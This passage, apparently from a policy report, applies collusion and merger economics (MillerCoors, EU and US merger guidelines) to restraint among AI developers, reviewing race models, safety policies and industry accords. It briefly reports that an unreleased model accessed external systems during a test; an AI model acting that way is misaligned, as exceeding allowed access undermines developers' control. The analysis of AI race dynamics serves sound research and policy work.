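Output from Saudi Arabia, the large producer, fell to about 3.4 million barrels a day in 1985, and late that year the kingdom stopped restricting production. The world oil price roughly halved in 1986. Saudi Arabia could have punished the other producers earlier, but doing so was expensive, and for several years it preferred to give up sales.

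### A merger of American brewers

The United States beer industry provides one of the best-documented cases of coordinated effects after a merger. In June 2008, the second- and third-largest brewers, Miller and Coors, combined their American businesses. The Department of Justice had allowed the deal partly because it expected lower transport costs. *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture* (Miller and Weinberg, 2017) studied supermarket beer prices from 2001 to 2011 and found that they rose abruptly soon after the merger, both for MillerCoors and for the market leader, Anheuser-Busch.

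A firm's best response to a more expensive rival is usually to charge more itself, so the leader's price rise does not prove collusion. Miller and Weinberg therefore estimated how readily drinkers switched between brands and calculated the static Nash equilibrium prices after the merger. Actual prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher, and markups over cost were 17 to 18 per cent higher. In their model, this gap would arise if each of the two brewers gave its rival's profit about a quarter of the weight it gave its own.

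That estimate depends on assumptions about costs and about how the brewers behaved before 2008. If Anheuser-Busch's costs had risen for some unrelated reason, the resulting price increase could look like collusion in the model. The Belgian brewer InBev took over Anheuser-Busch later in 2008, but InBev was known for cutting costs, which should have pushed prices down.

The main model also assumes no collusion before the merger. Miller, Sheu and Weinberg (2021) dropped this assumption in *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers*. In their model, the leader proposes an amount to add to competitive prices, and the other members of the group follow as long as none would gain by cheating. They estimate that this arrangement raised profits by 17 per cent above the competitive level in 2006 and 2007, and by 22 per cent in 2010 and 2011. Most of the increase came from the merger and other consolidation.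 On this account, the merger strengthened an existing form of price leadership.

The case fits Kühn's theory of firms with several brands, in which collusion becomes easier when the smallest firm gains brands and the largest does not. Coors, the smallest of the three main brewers, became part of a stronger second firm. But the merger also reduced the number of firms, so it does not isolate the effect of making them more equal. The two leading firms were still unequal in 2013, when the Department of Justice put Anheuser-Busch's share of national sales at 39 per cent and MillerCoors' at 26 per cent. Having a clear leader apparently made it easier for them to agree on a price, much as in the laboratory markets where a large firm could announce its price first.

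### What the merger rules say

The Commission's 2004 guidelines treated similarity between firms, especially in costs, market shares and capacity, as an aid to collusion. In December 2026 the Commission adopted replacements, which will apply to mergers notified after 1 January 2027, according to EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). Germany and France had pressed for changes, according to Euronews' *EU loosens merger rules to help companies become 'global champions'* (2026). The new guidelines update the guidance on coordination.

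The Commission gave more detail in draft merger guidelines published that April, which an Italian legal site reproduced as *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE sulle concentrazioni fra imprese* (2026). It still counts similar costs and capacities as factors that can help firms align their incentives, but adds that dissimilar firms can also coordinate, for example by following a market leader or dividing up the market. It regards following a leader as one of the easiest ways to reach an understanding, and says it requires less exchange of information. This approach fits the beer case better than a rule based on symmetry alone.

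The draft also covers mergers that remove a maverick. A firm can count as a maverick even if it has not disrupted collusion in the past, as long as its characteristics give it a reason to prefer a different strategy from its rivals. Larger firms may be able to coordinate even when a group of small firms does not take part. Firms can coordinate by limiting capacity, delaying new products or reducing investment, as well as by raising prices. The Commission also warns that artificial intelligence and pricing algorithms can make it easier for firms to monitor their rivals' behaviour.

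The Commission considers a return to normal competition to be enough retaliation to deter cheating in most cases. This may overstate the deterrent when firms have unequal capacities, because competition is then a milder punishment in the capacity model.

The US Merger Guidelines, which the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issued in December 2023 and kept in force after the change of administration in 2025, give mavericks more weight than symmetry. The agencies may conclude that a market is vulnerable to coordination if it is highly concentrated, if firms there have tried to coordinate before, or if the merger would eliminate a maverick. They treat similar incentives as a secondary consideration, noting that a firm with a small market share, for example, may be less willing to coordinate because it has more to gain by winning new customers.

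### Remedies that make firms more equal

Authorities often approve a merger on condition that the firms sell some of their assets. Of the 25 mergers in Davies and Olczak's sample, the Commission prohibited four and allowed 21 with remedies. Compte and colleagues, and later Fonseca and Normann, warned that remedies which make firms more equal can make collusion easier, although the experimental evidence for this is weak.

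The merger model shows how this could happen. Suppose a merger would leave three firms with 55, 30 and 15 per cent of the market, which the model classifies as single dominance. If the authority moved ten points from the largest firm to the second, the shares would be 45, 40 and 15 per cent, and the model would predict a finding of collective dominance. If it moved those ten points to the smallest firm instead, the shares would be 45, 30 and 25 per cent, and the model would predict no intervention.

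The Department of Justice avoided strengthening the second-largest brewer when Anheuser-Busch InBev, the largest, tried to buy the rest of Grupo Modelo, the brewer of Corona. Modelo had about 7 per cent of American sales and, according to the department, had often refused to follow the leader's price increases. Under a 2013 settlement, the companies sold Modelo's entire American business to Constellation Brands, a drinks company that brewed none of the leading domestic beers.

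## What does this imply for restraint among unequal AI developers?

An AI developer that delays a new model, or keeps safeguards that slow its work, gives up private gain, much as a colluding firm gives up sales. A rival may win its customers or overtake it. If the rivals hold back too, each developer loses less, and all of them face less risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. But each would gain still more by pressing ahead while the others waited. The market terms have rough equivalents:

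| In a market | Among AI developers |
|---|---|
| Colluding | Delaying a model, slowing research or keeping costly safeguards |
| Cheating | Speeding up or dropping safeguards while rivals hold back |
| Static Nash equilibrium | The speed and safeguards each developer would choose on its own |
| Low-cost firm | A developer that makes more progress with the same resources |
| Large firm | A developer with more computing power |

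The comparison between price collusion and restraint among AI developers covers only incentives. Collusion takes money from buyers, whereas restraint may protect the public from dangerous systems while delaying useful ones. The same conditions that protect buyers by making collusion difficult may therefore leave the public less safe when the firms are AI developers.

Developers can differ in model quality, computing power and revenue, and the same company may not lead in all three. The length of a company's lead also affects how long it can delay without losing that lead. A company that is two years ahead could wait for months and still be first, while one that expects a rival to overtake it within weeks could delay only briefly.

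Two leading developers delayed work in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). An unreleased model had accessed external systems during a test. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model and moved more than 100 staff to safety work. Its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). But a company can have its own reasons to fix weak safeguards, so neither case shows that the developers were responding to each other.

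In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices because recruits and customers reward companies that adopt them. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. In the laboratory, too, followers were most likely to copy a leader when doing so immediately raised their own profits. Copying a safety practice that attracts staff may have that effect, but copying a slower pace of development is less likely to.

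### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

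Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its July version, instead contains three promises that depend on its competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
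| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

Neither promise to delay applies if the leading developers are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations but does not commit to doing so. The second promise depends on every competitor, so one reckless developer is enough to suspend it, much as one maverick can prevent collusion.

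OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows a change in the opposite direction. If a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. By August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

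The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow development alone without regulation, according to Semafor. The two written policies are partly based on matching rivals, which is also how pairs of equal firms seem to learn to restrict output. But matching can spread weak safeguards as easily as strong ones.

### A lead can make caution cheaper

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The probability of disaster is then 1 minus that team's safety level. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity, or how much the teams mind losing to each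 other.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by g. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than s − g, for a payoff of about s − g. If the follower lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower therefore prefers not to overtake as long as s is at most g/e, so g/e is the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken.

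| Leader's gap | Risk of disaster, enmity 0.5 | Risk of disaster, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 50% |

A larger lead makes the race safer because the leader can take more precautions without losing. Armstrong and colleagues also find that extra teams, greater enmity and better information about the teams' capabilities can each increase the danger.

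*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies the last point. In its model, states compete less after learning that they are far apart, and more after learning that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

The follower may still take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries that can deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivalry is moderate or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the risky technology unless it catches up. A capable follower in a bitter rivalry may use it while still behind.

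Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, lets companies choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. They share the risk of a catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. In his main scenario, a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds of winning against a rival by about 2.5. Arriving one month earlier raises its expected payoff, through the contest alone, by

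κp(1 − p)Π ÷ (Πp + B)

Here p is the company's chance of winning, Π is the prize, B is what it keeps even if it loses, and κ, which measures how much early arrival matters, is 0.075. Gan uses the model for identical companies, but the formula can also describe one leader and two equal followers. The table uses his assumption that the prize is three times B.

| Leader's head start | Leader's gain from one month | Each follower's gain from one month |
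|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| One year | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Two years | 1.3% | 1.8% |

A long lead weakens every developer's reason to hurry, and the leader's most. But if the prize were only as large as B, a leader with a one-year head start would gain slightly more from speed than its followers (1.2 per cent compared with 1.1).

These models describe a different kind of restraint from the theory of collusion with unequal capacities, so they don't contradict its prediction that a larger leading firm makes collusion harder. A developer with a long lead can be cautious without its rivals' cooperation, just as a large firm can charge more when its rivals cannot serve all its customers. This is closer to a unilateral effect than to collusion. But people do not always use such an advantage. In Fonseca and Normann's 2008 experiment, the large firms rarely charged the top price.

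### A race between people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who raced in pairs, repeatedly choosing between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half and gave a higher immediate payoff. But each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Every race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

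Participants often chose Unsafe even when the maximum risk was 90 per cent, and the planned comparison found no significant difference between maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The main results come from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance:

- The clearest pattern was a response to the rival. The estimates imply that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 80 per cent higher after the opponent had done so (p = 0.002).
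- Being ahead made players more cautious in some situations. After both had chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). The effect was not significant when the analysis left out players' first choices (p = 0.113).

The second pattern did not hold after a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe. In that case, the same estimates imply that a larger lead slightly raised the odds of choosing Unsafe again. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recklessness spreads between rivals than that falling behind causes it. The setback affected only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not account for the danger to rivals and the public.

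### What carries over from the market experiments

There is only weak evidence that the weaker party restrains itself least. Mason's estimates for Cournot pairs were too imprecise to show which firm was responsible for the lack of restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma experiments gave mixed results. The race models don't settle the question either, since a laggard sometimes has little reason to gamble. The experiments therefore don't justify assuming that a lagging developer will be the hardest to persuade to hold back, though it may be.

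There is moderate evidence that inequality makes restraint harder to start. Unequal Cournot pairs stayed close to the static Nash equilibrium when they could not talk, but results were less consistent in experiments with unequal capacities and price-setting. In the small experiment on sharing ideas, players with a large initial advantage were less likely to share it. This suggests that a leading AI developer will find it easier to begin with a small concession than to give up much of its lead before anyone reciprocates.

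Rivals could respond to such a concession by slowing down or speeding up. Firms usually follow a price increase but respond to a cut in output by producing more. In Gan's model, when AI companies are nearly level, rivals respond to one company's restraint by slowing down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), where N is the number of companies, and by speeding up if it is smaller. The threshold is 0 for two companies, 3 for three and 8 for four. Leading by example is therefore more likely to work with few companies and a large prize. With three companies and Gan's main assumptions, a small act of restraint has no effect on rivals' speed.

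The strongest finding is that free conversation helps unequal firms agree. It worked much better than price announcements, partly because it let firms settle how much each would sell. AI developers would similarly have to agree on how much each would hold back. If everyone slowed down by the same proportion, the leader could keep its advantage, while a common ceiling on capability would let the followers catch up. In the Cournot experiments, low-cost firms were worse off when firms could talk, so a leading developer has reason to worry about the terms of an agreement.

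A leader could offer compensation instead. In the model in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. This works like a side payment. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small.

The developers have already made one joint public commitment. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Gan points out that it has no penalties and does not limit the speed of development.

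That omission could matter if companies use better safeguards as a reason to go faster. In Gan's main scenario, companies spend 5 per cent of their computing power on safety and the risk of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Requiring every company to spend 25 per cent lowers the risk only to 54 per cent, because they also speed up. Adding a common limit on research lowers it to 4 per cent. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from an AI Futures Project scenario, so these figures illustrate the mechanism rather than forecast the risk.

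Consolidation has no clear effect on mutual restraint. In the capacity experiment, prices were higher with fewer firms and lower when capacities were unequal, so the effect of a merger depended on which firms combined. If the same holds for AI, a merger of two developers could make agreement easier by reducing the number of parties, but harder by leaving the remaining developers more unequal.

Race models give more reason to expect fewer developers to be safer, even without any agreement. The results below come from Gan.

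| Number of identical companies | Share of computing power for research on capability | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 81% |

With fewer companies, each bears more of the risk it creates and has fewer rivals to beat. But the model keeps each company's computing power the same when the number of companies changes. A real merger would combine the partners' resources, which could speed up their research and make the industry less equal.

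### Where the comparison breaks down

A firm that cheats on a cartel gains for a while and then loses when its rivals retaliate, but an AI developer that breaks an agreement on restraint might keep its gains. AI models already help to build their successors, and in a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic employees, the typical respondent estimated producing about four times as much with AI assistance as without it, according to Quartz (2026). A temporary advantage could therefore grow, as it did in the laboratory contest where having power made it easier to gain more.

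Collusion is harder to sustain if cheating gives a firm a permanent lead. In the Cournot example with two equal firms, the minimum discount factor for collusion was 0.53. If the cheating firm instead earned 850 in every later period, rather than 711, the formula would give (900 − 800) ÷ (900 − 850), or 2. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so the firm would cheat however patient it was. A shared risk of catastrophe could give an AI developer a reason to hold back, but only if it believed that its own restraint would noticeably reduce that risk.

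The race may also have few rounds. Experimenters let firms meet 30 times or more, while developers release a limited number of major models and may expect one of them to settle the contest. Such a release would be like a known last period, since nobody could retaliate afterward. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but notes that fear of this could drive otherwise responsible developers to cut corners.

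Cheating among AI developers is also hard to see, whereas participants in most of the market experiments saw every rival's choice after each period. According to Quartz, Anthropic argued in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that those who continue while others pause could take the lead. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, a verifiable pause would need agreed thresholds, a body with the authority to call it, and a way to confirm that rivals had stopped, none of which existed at the time.

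Outside inspectors could help, depending on what they publish. Amodei proposes that every leading developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. Evidence that a company is keeping its promises makes restraint easier to sustain, but in the race models, learning that a rival is close behind can make a developer less cautious.

Even when developers detect cheating, they have no good way to punish it. A price war hurts the cheater and helps buyers, but a developer that drops its own safeguards in response to cheating may do little harm to the rival and adds to a danger that falls on everyone, including people who had no say. Withholding shared discoveries would be a better punishment, because it would hurt the rival without making the retaliating developer's models less safe.

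Developers who tried to coordinate by talking, as the successful pairs in the laboratory did, could also face problems under competition law. The European Commission's draft merger guidelines treat delaying new products as a possible form of coordination. A safety agreement might be lawful, especially with government approval, but companies that were unsure would have a reason to avoid discussing how fast to develop AI.

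A law that applied to every developer would remove much of this difficulty, since no developer would have to trust a rival's promise. Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits that would prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. OpenAI has argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In Gan's main scenario, a common limit on research lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, while one company acting alone achieves much less.

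Governments also compete with each other, though. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make its accord binding, but Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the accord's terms as pressing ahead and leaving companies to police themselves. Officials who fear falling behind another country might accept a risk they would otherwise reject. A national speed limit would restrain domestic rivals equally, but their government would still face the same choice between caution and speed in competing with other countries.
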